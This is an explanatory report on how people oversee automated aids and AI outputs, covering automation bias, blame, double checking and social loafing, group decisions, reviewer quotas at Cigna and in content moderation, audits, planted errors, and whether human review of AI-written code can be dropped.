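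Douer and Meyer conclude that managers may blame users for bad outcomes when the users were right to trust the system. Their experiment did not measure blame, since observers rated only how much the user had contributed. But in an earlier study of a factory control room, Douer and colleagues found that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. Similarly, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers even for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

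People can also place some of the blame on an aid. In an experiment reported in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision and rated the human's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when the AI was barely involved and 3.87 when it was heavily involved. This is not surprising, because the scenarios also described how much authority the human had. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people divide responsibility between a driver and a warning system if the system uses AI, but not if it is purely mechanical. In one of three studies in *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, the more blame people placed on either the human or the machine, the less they placed on the other.

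These findings are compatible, because observers may blame users less when an AI is involved but still more than the users' actual influence justifies. The effect on reliance depends on whether observers blame users more for wrongly agreeing with the AI or for wrongly overruling it. If a manager thinks that a competent person should catch every error, wrongly agreeing might bring three times as much blame as wrongly overruling. A reviewer who wants to minimize blame will then agree only if they think the AI is at least 75% likely to be right, so they will overrule it when they think it is 70% likely to be right. If that estimate is accurate, overruling the AI in ten such cases causes about seven errors instead of three.

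*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an ongoing experiment, varies both participants' trust in an AI tool and their accountability for its errors. Participants forecast demand for a product with or without the tool. The trial began in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027.

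## Do two people catch more of an aid's errors than one?

Two people checking an aid catch fewer of its errors than you would expect from how many each catches alone, partly because each tends to check less when someone else is also checking. In several experiments, pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. But most of these experiments were too small to show that the second person made no difference. A second person did help when each member of the pair expected feedback on their own performance.

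### The arithmetic of double checking

Suppose someone checking an aid alone catches 60% of its errors. If a second person also catches 60%, and their misses are unrelated, 16% of the errors (0.4 × 0.4) get past both of them, so the pair catches 84%. The table compares this with three less favourable cases.

| | Each person catches | The pair catches |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses | 60% | 84% |
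| Half the errors are easy to spot and half are hard | 90% of the easy ones, 30% of the hard ones | 75% |
| Unrelated misses, but each person relaxes | 40% | 64% |
| Both miss exactly the same errors | 60% | 60% |

Two people who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. In the second row, the pair catches 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones. An aid can make both people more likely to miss the same error by showing them the same convincing wrong answer.

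Two people can each be a good deal less careful than one person working alone and still catch slightly more of an aid's errors, provided their misses are unrelated. If one person catches 60% of the errors, each member of the pair would have to drop to about 37% before the advantage disappeared.

A second person will also reject some correct outputs. Suppose that the aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, and that each person independently accepts 40% of its wrong outputs and rejects 10% of its correct ones. Someone working alone makes 13 errors, accepting 4 wrong outputs and rejecting 9 correct ones. If either member of a pair can reject an output, the pair accepts only 1.6 wrong outputs but rejects about 17 correct ones, for a total of about 19 errors. A pair can avoid this by rechecking the outputs they disagree on instead of automatically rejecting them.

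Engineers use the same arithmetic when they install backup parts. If a part fails one time in ten, two independent parts fail together one time in a hundred. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that people, unlike parts, know about each other. They cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three then do better than one person, but larger crews can do worse. For example, if one person catches 90% of errors and each additional person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two or three people together catch about 94%, four catch 91% and five catch 83%.

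### Forty-eight pairs and forty-eight individuals

Skitka's W/PANES experiment on instructions to verify also compared students working alone with students working in pairs. Each individual or pair had six chances to make an omission error and six to make a commission error. In each pair, one student was the pilot and the other the co-pilot, and the experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

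There were reasons to expect that two people would catch more errors than one, and reasons to expect that they would catch fewer. People often do simple, familiar tasks better when others are present, and two people should notice more than one. But Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

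The students made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors across pairs and individuals. Having a co-pilot did not significantly change either number. The abstract of the published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), describes teams and solo performers as "equally likely" to make both kinds of error.

That claim is too strong. By a rough calculation from how much the students' error counts varied, the experiment could measure the difference between pairs and individuals only to within about 0.7 errors out of six. It could easily have missed the effect of a co-pilot who prevented half an error per session.

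The experiment does provide evidence against the most optimistic estimate of how much a second person helps. If the two students' misses had been unrelated and neither had relaxed, the overall average of 1.85 omission errors would imply averages of about 2.6 for individuals and 1.1 for pairs. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected a difference that large.

But the setup made it hard for the co-pilot to help. Co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for duties such as navigation and radio calls. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red had to tell the pilot within ten seconds. Co-pilots may have loafed, been too busy with arithmetic, or spoken up too late. The experimenters recorded only the crew's responses, so it is hard to tell which of these happened.

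Real crews also divide their duties, so the arithmetic problems made the task more realistic in that respect. In a fairer test of whether two people notice more errors than one, the second person would have their own button and no other task.

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published a parallel simulation with professional pilots in 2001. According to Skitka's NASA report, it included only two-person crews, although Cymek and colleagues cite it as evidence that teams do no better than individuals. Comparing these crews with solo pilots therefore requires results from a different experiment, such as the 1998 one with about 25 pilots, and the pilots and flights may have differed in other ways. The 2001 experiment shows that professional crews still make these errors, but it is much weaker evidence about how many more errors each pilot would have made alone.

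### Knowing that someone else is watching

To find out whether people loaf, experimenters need to record what each person checks. Domeinski and colleagues did this in 2007, as did Manzey and two colleagues in 2013. According to Cymek and colleagues' summary of both experiments, people who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same automation checked it less than people who believed they were alone, and were more likely to miss its failures. But the people working alone checked nearly everything, which left a pair little room to do better. The experiments therefore showed that individuals relax, but not whether this harms a pair's overall performance.

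Cymek, Jahn and Manzey designed an experiment to compare the combined work of two people with that of one. Thirty-six participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They had to order chemicals using mental arithmetic, change the coolant in two vessels by opening valves in the right sequence, and monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, a participant had to click on two readings. The system made 144 diagnoses, all correct, although the participants had learned that it was not perfect.

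Half of the participants worked alone. The others met a partner, who then sat at the next workstation behind a partition and monitored the same system. They learned that only the team's result would count and that both partners would get credit if either detected an error. They still did the ordering and coolant tasks alone.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112 | 78% |
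| A person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125 | 87% |

People with a partner checked significantly fewer diagnoses (p = 0.03). They also checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. Pairs had a clear advantage for about the first eight minutes, but it almost disappeared afterwards. The two groups rated their own motivation similarly, so people may not notice or admit that they are relaxing.

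The combined total for pairs was 13 checks higher than the total for people working alone, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person, but their averages suggest that it only reduced the benefit. If both partners had checked 78% of diagnoses without coordinating, together they would have covered about 95%, or 137 out of 144. That would have been 25 more than people working alone, so the pairs achieved about half of the possible gain.

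The data don't firmly support either reading. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with anything from a loss of 6 checks to a gain of 31. The reported test also seems to count each pair twice, which would make the uncertainty even larger.

This experiment contained no automation failures, so it measured only checking. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) added failures in two further experiments. Participants who worked with a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than participants working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback after the session, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

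A 25% drop in each partner's detection rate should not usually erase a pair's advantage. If someone working alone finds 60% of failures, the drop leaves each partner finding 45%, and together they would still find 70% if their misses were unrelated. The advantage disappears entirely only if people working alone find about 89% or more. If the solo rate is lower and pairs still show no gain, then either partners tended to miss the same failures or the experiment was too small to detect the gain.

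Even if partners don't communicate, they could miss the same failures. They have the same other tasks and may be busiest at the same moments. They have also watched the same automation work correctly for equally long, so they may become complacent at the same time.

### Why a conscientious person might relax

Someone who cares fully about the outcome can still have a reason to check less when a partner is also checking, so social loafing may not reflect laziness or a weak sense of responsibility. In the earlier example, checking an output prevented an average loss of 2 units and took an idle person 1 unit of effort. If a partner will catch 60% of the errors anyway, the same check prevents an average loss of only 0.8 units and is no longer worth the effort.

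The partner can reason in the same way. Each has no reason to check if the other checks everything, but good reason to check everything if the other checks nothing. Unless they agree on who does what, they may settle into each checking half of the outputs. Checking and skipping then seem equally worthwhile, because a check is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit, which just offsets the burden of checking.

If a check always reveals an error, someone working alone would catch every error, because they would check every output. The two partners, choosing separately, would leave a quarter of the outputs unchecked by either of them, so they would catch only 75% of the errors. This illustrates the general result of the theoretical paper *Redundancy and Reliability*, that free riding can make a system with more backup less reliable.

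In this example, the partners would catch every error, with half the effort each, if they agreed that one would check the first half of the outputs and the other the second half. But they would lose the benefit of a second opinion on each output. Dividing the work therefore makes sense when people miss errors because they don't look, and much less sense when they look and fail to recognise the error.

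The model also shows why individual feedback could help. When partners know that someone will examine their results separately, missing an error reflects badly on the person who missed it even if the other catches it, so checking is worthwhile whatever the other does. In the 2018 experiments, expecting the feedback was enough, since participants were to receive it only after the session.

### Checking what someone else has already checked

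Many workplaces have people check in sequence, as when one nurse prepares a dose and another confirms it. The second person can then see how good the first person's work usually is. Cymek and Manzey tested this arrangement in 2022 with a task in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. According to the summary in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), second inspectors who found that the first made almost no errors checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

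A good first inspector makes the second inspector's job less rewarding. If 10% of products are defective and the first person catches 95% of the defects, only about one in 200 products that reach the second person is defective, so the second person could check for an hour and find nothing.

Even a careless second check can help. If the first person catches 95% of the errors and the second catches half of the rest, together they catch 97.5%. Double checking makes things worse only if the first person also becomes less careful because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. If that lowered the first person's rate to 85%, the same second check would bring the total to only 92.5%, less than one careful person caught alone.

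*Lean back or lean in?*, by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students looked for defects such as scratches and cracked capacitors in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except in a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the experimenters could measure how much of each board they examined. Some students worked alone, and the others received boards on which the robot appeared to have marked the defects. The marks were correct and complete for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter the robot missed five defects.

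Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, compared with 3.30 for students working after the robot. Yet both groups examined about the same area of each board and spent about the same time on it. The students working with the robot also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed, much like the AutoCAMS participants who seem to have opened a contradictory reading without taking it in.

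The evidence is weaker than the article suggests. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A conventional two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.07.

The rarity of unmarked defects, as well as loafing, could explain the result. In the last quarter, students working alone had 24 defects to find, while those working after the robot had only five that it had not already marked, and none in the earlier quarters. People searching for rare targets tend to miss more of them even when they work alone. To separate the two explanations, experimenters could ask some people to inspect boards with equally rare defects and tell them that nobody had inspected the boards before.

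The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If students kept all its marks and added an average of 3.3 of the other five, together they found about 98% of the defects, compared with about 80% for students alone. As in Skitka's study of eighty students, an aid can improve the overall result even if it makes people less watchful.

### Groups that discuss AI advice

In the monitoring experiments, partners worked side by side or one after the other. A group that discusses AI advice has to agree on one answer, so someone who spots an error has to persuade the others.

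Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared groups and individuals who used an AI to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. Their accuracy varied less between types of defendant, which Chiang and colleagues count as fairer. They were also willing to give the AI more of the credit for correct decisions.

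Majority voting could produce this pattern even if nobody loafs. Suppose each of three people follows correct advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time. The table compares how often the group follows the advice under majority voting and under a rule that lets any one member block it.

| | Follow correct advice | Follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 60% |
| Three people, majority decides | 97% | 65% |
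| Three people, any one can block the advice | 73% | 22% |

A group that decides by majority is more likely than a single member to do whatever most members would do alone. If each person followed wrong advice 40% of the time, the majority would follow it 35% of the time, which is an improvement. A group therefore offers the least protection against the errors that most people find convincing. Letting one person block the advice prevents many more of these errors, but it also makes the group reject more than a quarter of the correct advice.

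These figures assume that members decide separately and then vote. In a discussion, the first person to agree with the AI may make it harder for others to object, or one member may know something that changes everyone's mind. Chiang and colleagues' results don't show how much each contributed.

Evidence from real decisions is still limited. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child protection teams used an algorithm to help them make decisions. The algorithm improved the results, and the paper suggests that working in teams may have been part of the reason, citing earlier research in which groups using AI made better decisions than individuals. But the researchers had no individuals to compare with the teams, so they could only examine whether the benefit varied with daily changes in team size.

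Another option is to show one person a second opinion without discussion, which Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested in three experiments. When people always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation, they followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected more correct ones. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask for a peer's opinion, they sometimes relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. A plausible reason is that people who ask only when they are unsure accept most of the easy, correct advice without seeing a second opinion.

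Adding more AIs has had mixed results. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from one, three or five AIs. Three AIs improved decisions in two of the three tasks, but not in predicting reoffending. Like two people, several AIs can make the same mistake, especially if the AIs learned from similar data. A person who sees three AIs agree may then become more confident in a wrong answer.

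### Appointing someone to disagree

An organisation can also use a devil's advocate, which is a person, or now sometimes a language model, assigned to argue against the answer that a group favours.

In a randomised experiment on group decisions with AI advice, some language models argued against the AI's recommendation and others against the majority's opinion. The results suggested that arguing against the AI's recommendation could help groups follow it more selectively. The choice of what to argue against probably matters because a majority may already disagree with the AI, and challenging that majority would push the group towards the AI's answer even if that answer is wrong.

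*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a similar idea in groups where three senior members outnumbered one junior member. Counterarguments from a language model made the atmosphere more open and people more satisfied with the discussion. A more open atmosphere could make it easier for a junior doctor, for example, to question a diagnosis that the senior doctors and the AI agree on. But satisfaction is a poor measure of whether groups catch more errors, since people can enjoy a discussion and still reach the wrong answer.

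Having the language model speak for the junior member seems to work less well. In a related experiment, the model rephrased that person's points so that nobody could tell who had made them. This often made participants feel less safe to speak and less satisfied.

A devil's advocate who objects to everything doesn't show the group which advice is wrong. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the group would otherwise accept all its advice. If the advocate talks the group out of 5% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, the group avoids 3 errors but makes 4.5 new ones. With this aid, the advocate reduces total errors only if the group rejects wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which it rejects correct advice.

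That is a demanding standard, and whether groups can meet it depends on how easily they can check the objection. If an advocate says "the scan from March shows the same shadow", the group can look at that scan. A general warning that AI systems can be wrong gives them equal reason to doubt every answer.

### Keeping the second judgement separate

Making each person's contribution identifiable is the clearest way to make a second person more useful. The 2018 monitoring experiments varied whether partners expected individual feedback. When they did, their checking returned and pairs regained their advantage over one person. The participants worked for one session in a laboratory, so it is uncertain how long the effect would last among colleagues who work together every day.

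There is less direct evidence for hiding the first person's answer from the second. Second inspectors relaxed after seeing that the first made few errors, and they would have had less reason to relax if they couldn't see the first inspector's results. The luggage-screening experiments also suggest that people cope better with a deadline if they search before seeing an aid's advice. But none of these experiments compared second checkers who saw an earlier answer with others who inspected the same items without seeing it.

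A second person's independence from the aid may matter as much as their independence from the first person. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that people err in 40% of cases when they see wrong advice, but in only 10% when they work without an aid. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, two people who both see the wrong advice will both err in 16% of cases, compared with 4% if only one of them sees it.

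The drawback is that there are more disagreements to settle. If the aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, the person using it accepts 95% of its correct advice, and each case has only two possible answers, the two people will disagree on about 17 of the 100 cases. The aid will have been right in most of those. Someone then has to re-examine each one with enough time to find out who was correct, because a reviewer who always sides with the aid wastes the second person's work.

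## What do these findings mean for people who review many automated outputs an hour?

People who have less than a minute to review each output from an automated aid cannot fully check most of them, however careful they are. Telling them to check more will achieve little unless they also get fewer outputs, faster ways to check or help in choosing what to check. Studies at airports and hospitals have measured how often fast reviewers miss weapons and tumours, but there is much less evidence on how often people with a quota approve an aid's mistakes.

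### Five hundred outputs in eight hours

Suppose that a reviewer has to approve or reject 500 of an aid's outputs in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 58 seconds for each. A full check takes three minutes, so the reviewer can fully check at most 160. The aid is wrong on 10 of the 500, and a full check catches 90% of errors. If the reviewer picks the 160 at random, then on average

errors caught = 10 × (160 ÷ 500) × 0.9 ≈ 2.9.

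About seven errors get through, nearly all of them in outputs that the reviewer never checked. Even if the reviewer checked the other outputs perfectly, they would catch only 3.2 errors. The table shows what would help more.

| Arrangement | Full checks | Errors caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks at random | 160 | 2.9 |
| One reviewer has a risk score that puts 7 of the 10 errors among the outputs checked | 160 | 6.3 |
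| One reviewer has a better display, so a check takes 90 seconds | 320 | 5.8 |
| Two reviewers have 250 outputs each | 320 | 5.8 |
| Four reviewers have 125 outputs each | 500 | 9.0 |

Halving the time each check takes helps as much as adding a second reviewer. A risk score can help even more, but only if it gives high scores to the outputs that contain errors. If the score is based on the aid's own confidence, and that confidence is high for most of its mistakes, the 160 riskiest outputs might contain only one of the ten errors, fewer than 160 outputs chosen at random would contain on average.

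Cutting one person's quota from 500 outputs to 250 doubles the share of errors they catch, because they catch the same 2.9 errors a day and 250 outputs contain only five errors. The employer still has to find someone to review the other 250.

The reviewer could instead spend 58 seconds on every output. This is better than fully checking a third of them if a 58-second look catches more than 29% of errors. It probably would if most errors are visible on the screen, but not if the reviewer has to open another document to find them.

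The estimate of 160 full checks is too optimistic. If it takes 10 seconds to open and approve an output without checking it, and breaks and messages take up an hour of the day, the reviewer has time for about 119 full checks and catches about two errors. The messages also compete for attention, and a reviewer who sees the aid's answer first is more likely to accept it when hurried. The effect of tiredness is harder to predict, because the students who checked more carefully after a sleepless night had minutes to spare between faults, and this reviewer does not. The experiments varied only one or two of these conditions at a time, so their results don't show how large the combined effect would be.

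### How fast do people review, and what do they miss?

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) followed 41 baggage screeners at an international airport for four months. The airport's software inserted pictures of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real bags and recorded whether screeners noticed them. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England.

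Evidence from the other jobs is less direct. The University of Queensland (2025) describes a researcher's interviews with content moderators in India. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, examined two months of internal dashboards from a US health insurer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by AI coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject.

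| Job | Time per item | Targets and scores | Measured misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage screening | 3.6 seconds on average | Share of planted threats found | 14.5% of planted threats |
| Breast screening | 36 seconds (median) | Experts set their own pace | 19% of cancers came to light after screening, within three years |
| Content moderation | 15–20 seconds | About 1,500 items in eight hours | None |
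| Insurance requests for advance approval | 4 minutes allotted | Cases cleared, weighted by allotted time | None |
| AI-written code | Not recorded | No common standard | None, but 61% of changes had no recorded review |

The misses in baggage and breast screening are failures to find something in an image, so they don't show how often people approve an aid's wrong answer. The 19% also includes cancers that were not yet visible at screening.

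Buser and colleagues found that baggage screeners detected threats equally well throughout a session when they viewed a low or average number of images per minute. When the number was high, they detected fewer threats as the session went on. They also spent less time on each image and sent fewer bags for a manual search, which suggests that they were saving effort. In an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez, detection similarly fell from 94% to 87% after half an hour at more than 5.4 images a minute, so misses roughly doubled.

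Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, found the same pattern in 642,035 decisions on planted threats, but the effects of pace and time were small, and differences between screeners mattered more. The screeners usually worked for about 20 minutes at a time, so the result does not show that eight hours at high speed would be harmless.

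In breast screening, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no drop in cancer detection as experts examined 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. The experts sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. In part of the study, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders. Both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went on, so the trend can't be due to the riskiest women coming first.

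Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, found the opposite for CT scans of the colon, which took about half an hour each. Seven radiologists found polyps or cancers, later confirmed, in 12.3% of patients whose scans they read first that day, but in 7.6% of those whose scans they read fifth or later. This evidence is weaker, because radiologists may have read the most urgent scans first. Differences between the tasks could also explain the opposite results, since an expert may take in much of a mammogram at a glance but has to examine a colon bit by bit.

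People took part in the recorded review of only about 16% of the AI-written pull requests, by the paper's counts, though maintainers may have read other changes without commenting. The share varies greatly with the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) has review records for 5.4% of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex and 51.2% by GitHub's Copilot. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that projects closed Codex's pull requests about ten times faster than human ones, which could mean that the review was shallow or the changes were simpler.

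When people do review AI-written code, they seem to examine it rather than simply approve it. They exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). But reviewers may choose the changes that look most doubtful, and the number of rounds doesn't show how many defects they missed.

### What a quota rewards

A quota makes people accountable for speed even if nobody tells them to skip checks. In the worked example, a full check takes the time allotted to three outputs, so a reviewer who wants to stay on schedule has to approve about two outputs unseen for each one they check. People accountable for speed also checked less in the 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues.

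Cigna's dashboard shows how a score can limit checking time. By Rucker and Armstrong's reconstruction, which matched the figures for 87% of the doctors,

score = cases cleared × minutes allotted per case ÷ minutes worked.

In 2020 Cigna told one of its doctors, Debby Day, to score at least 70% or risk dismissal. A doctor who spends six minutes on each case allotted four can score at most 4 ÷ 6 = 67%, even without pausing all day. Reaching 70% means spending at most 5 minutes 43 seconds on each four-minute case. Day says that careful reading took longer and revealed serious mistakes, such as a nurse's file that gave the wrong body part for a scan. Cigna disputes this account, saying that the allotted times were averages rather than limits, that it mainly used the dashboard to plan staffing and that it expects thorough reviews.

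Quotas encourage reviewers to make whichever decision is quickest. The moderators in India commonly chose the option that took the least time, and NRI Affairs quotes one who would never recommend showing a post to fewer people, because that took longer. Day and another former Cigna doctor say that denying a request was quicker than approving it because the nurse had already drafted the reasons. Cigna says that approving is quicker. If an aid fills in its recommended answer but leaves the reviewer to write any objection, agreeing is quicker, which gives hurried reviewers a reason to agree.

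Reviewers are under more pressure if they lose pay for missing the target. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* summarises a report by the labour rights group Equidem, in which workers said that moderators in Colombia and Kenya had 7 to 12 seconds per case and that employers used pay cuts as discipline.

Employers often set an accuracy target as well, but it may not protect against rare errors. According to NRI Affairs, the moderators had to be at least 95% accurate. If an aid is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer could approve every output without checking and be 98% accurate, yet catch none of the aid's errors. A better target would be the share of the aid's errors that the reviewer catches.

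### Why reviewers may not know what they miss

When errors are rare, reviewing carelessly feels much like reviewing carefully. In the worked example, someone who fully checks 160 outputs a day finds about three errors. Someone who checks only 16 a day finds one error every three or four days and could easily conclude that the aid hardly needs checking. Reviewers don't learn about the errors they approve unless a customer appeals or something goes wrong. Day says that she and others asked Cigna how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them.

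People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a full check may also catch fewer than the 90% of errors assumed above, especially if the aid is accurate and makes few errors.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

A sensible first step is to time some full checks and compare the result with the quota. This takes a few hours and would reveal the problem in the worked example. Spatola (2026) similarly argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that governments should test whether a job allows realistic scrutiny under time pressure.

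#### Workload caps

If a lack of time limits checking, capping the number of outputs each person reviews helps, as long as the employer hires people to review the rest. Suppose a reviewer costs $300 a day. Hiring a second one catches 2.9 more errors a day, at about $104 each, so the cap is worthwhile if an uncaught error does more than $104 of damage.

The field evidence for workload caps is mixed. Buser and colleagues calculate that preventing high workloads would improve detection only slightly at their airport, because just 15% of images came at those times. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling radiologists' reading rate raises missed findings by 25%. If they missed 10% of findings before, they would miss 12.5% afterwards, a modest increase but across twice as many scans.

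#### Protected checking time

Setting aside time for full checks, with no quota, should help for the same reason. An extra hour a day is enough for 20 checks, which would catch an error about every three days. The extra time costs an hour's pay a day and delays other work.

A minimum time per item is less certain to help. Obaro and colleagues suggest spending at least 20 minutes on a colon scan, but in their data radiologists who took 16% longer than their colleagues found only about 1% more polyps. Reviewers could also let the time pass without thinking. Jovchevski and colleagues propose software that interrupts people to make them reflect on the aid's advice. If a 15-second prompt appeared for every output, the prompts would take more than two hours in a day of 500 outputs, so a busy employer would have to limit them to risky cases.

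Protecting people from distraction may be cheaper. In Latscha and colleagues' data, screeners missed 13.1% of planted threats when they worked beside the passenger queue. The same screeners missed about 1.1 percentage points fewer in a quiet room, a drop of roughly one in eleven misses. They spent about 0.6 seconds longer on the images where they missed a threat. The rooms may have differed in other ways, such as lighting, so noise and impatient passengers may not explain the whole difference.

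#### Scheduled breaks

European rules limit continuous baggage screening to 20 minutes, but the evidence for this limit is weak. Buser and colleagues randomly assigned screeners to keep the usual limit or to work for up to an hour, stopping when they felt tired. Both groups found about 86% of planted threats. By a rough calculation, the study could have missed a difference of about four percentage points. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2019) also found no difference between security officers who took breaks during a one-hour simulation and those who did not.

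Compulsory breaks could do harm in breast screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that experts called back more healthy women just after a break, without finding more cancers. They recommend letting experts choose when to stop. Breaks are more likely to improve detection when someone else sets a fast pace, as in Meuter and Lacherez's data, and they may be worth having for the reviewers' comfort. With a ten-minute break every hour, the reviewer in the worked example would do about 27 fewer full checks a day.

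#### Audits of a random sample

In an audit, someone fully checks a random sample of outputs that reviewers have already approved. Small audits reveal little when errors are rare. If seven of the roughly 500 outputs approved in a day contain errors, an auditor who checks 50 has about an even chance of finding no errors.

A month of such audits covers 1,000 outputs. The auditor would find about 13 errors that this reviewer missed, compared with about two for a reviewer who lets through one error a day. That difference is enough to tell the two reviewers apart, but the checking takes 50 hours. An employer who only needs to assess the whole team can spread the same 1,000 checks across all the reviewers. The audit also shows how often the aid's errors reach customers, which an employer can't learn by counting the errors that reviewers catch.

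#### Planted errors

Planting errors is a faster way to measure reviewers. Airports typically insert fake threats into 1% to 4% of bags and tell screeners immediately whether they found one. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Screeners with better scores were also more likely to catch testers trying to smuggle real prohibited items through, so the scores measure a useful skill.

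A reliable score takes many tests. With about 100 per screener, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80%, and ideally more than 90%, for decisions that affect individuals. By the formula they use, reaching 80% takes about 170 tests and reaching 90% takes about 390. An employer who planted 15 errors a day among the 500 outputs would need seven working days to reach 100 tests and 26 to reach 390. The number of tests needed will differ in other jobs, because it depends on how much reviewers vary and how hard the planted errors are.

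Planted errors have to look like the aid's real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six fake threats looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimate that without the badly aligned threats, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the fake threats instead of 11.7%. This distortion is small, but we could expect a larger one if an employer planted obvious nonsense among an AI's fluent and plausible mistakes.

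Planted errors could plausibly make people better at finding real ones, because they make errors less rare and provide the missing feedback, but these studies tested how well the method measures performance, not whether people improve. In the worked example, 15 planted errors take about 14 minutes of the reviewer's day. Someone also has to write them, and the software must remove them before they reach a customer. In return, the employer gets a score for catching errors, which can balance the score for speed.

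#### Independent second review

Having a second person review every output doubles the labour. If two people each pick 160 of the same 500 outputs at random, they will often pick the same ones, and together they catch about 4.9 errors, compared with 5.8 if they split the 500 evenly. Second review is more practical in English breast screening, where two experts examine every woman's mammograms and each needs only about a minute on average.

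### When to remove the human check

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing most AI-written code. Agents write it faster than people can read it, so the queue grows and review becomes a hurried formality. Instead, a separate agent would review each change, and a person would step in only when the agents flag uncertainty or the change is too risky.

This argument is persuasive for outputs that a person approves without looking. If the reviewer in the worked example spends 10 seconds approving each unchecked output, dropping that step lets no more errors through and frees about an hour, enough for 20 more full checks. It also stops customers and managers from believing someone has looked at these outputs.

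Even a full check can add little, because reviewers can also reject correct outputs. The reviewer catches 2.9 errors in 160 full checks, but causes more errors than they prevent if they wrongly reject more than about 1.8% of the correct outputs they check. Removing the check is then reasonable if wrong approvals and wrong rejections do similar damage, but not if a wrong approval can kill someone and a wrong rejection only causes a delay.

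ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, using a system that didn't require them to open the patient's file. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas spending three minutes on each case would have taken 15,000 hours. The Cigna Group says the software compares billing codes for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and that doctors' offices can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code.

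A doctor who signs after 1.2 seconds can hardly catch any errors, so removing that step would take away little protection. But many US states require a doctor to make the final decision on denials, because the consequences for patients can be serious. An insurer that wants the doctor's decision to be meaningful could approve simple claims automatically and give doctors enough time to review the ones it might deny.

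*The End of Code Review* does not provide good enough evidence to justify replacing people with a second AI. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted 16.6% of the changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by people. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been good, but the gap gives reason to doubt that AI reviewers can already do the whole job. Two AIs may also make the same mistake, in which case neither would flag it for a person.

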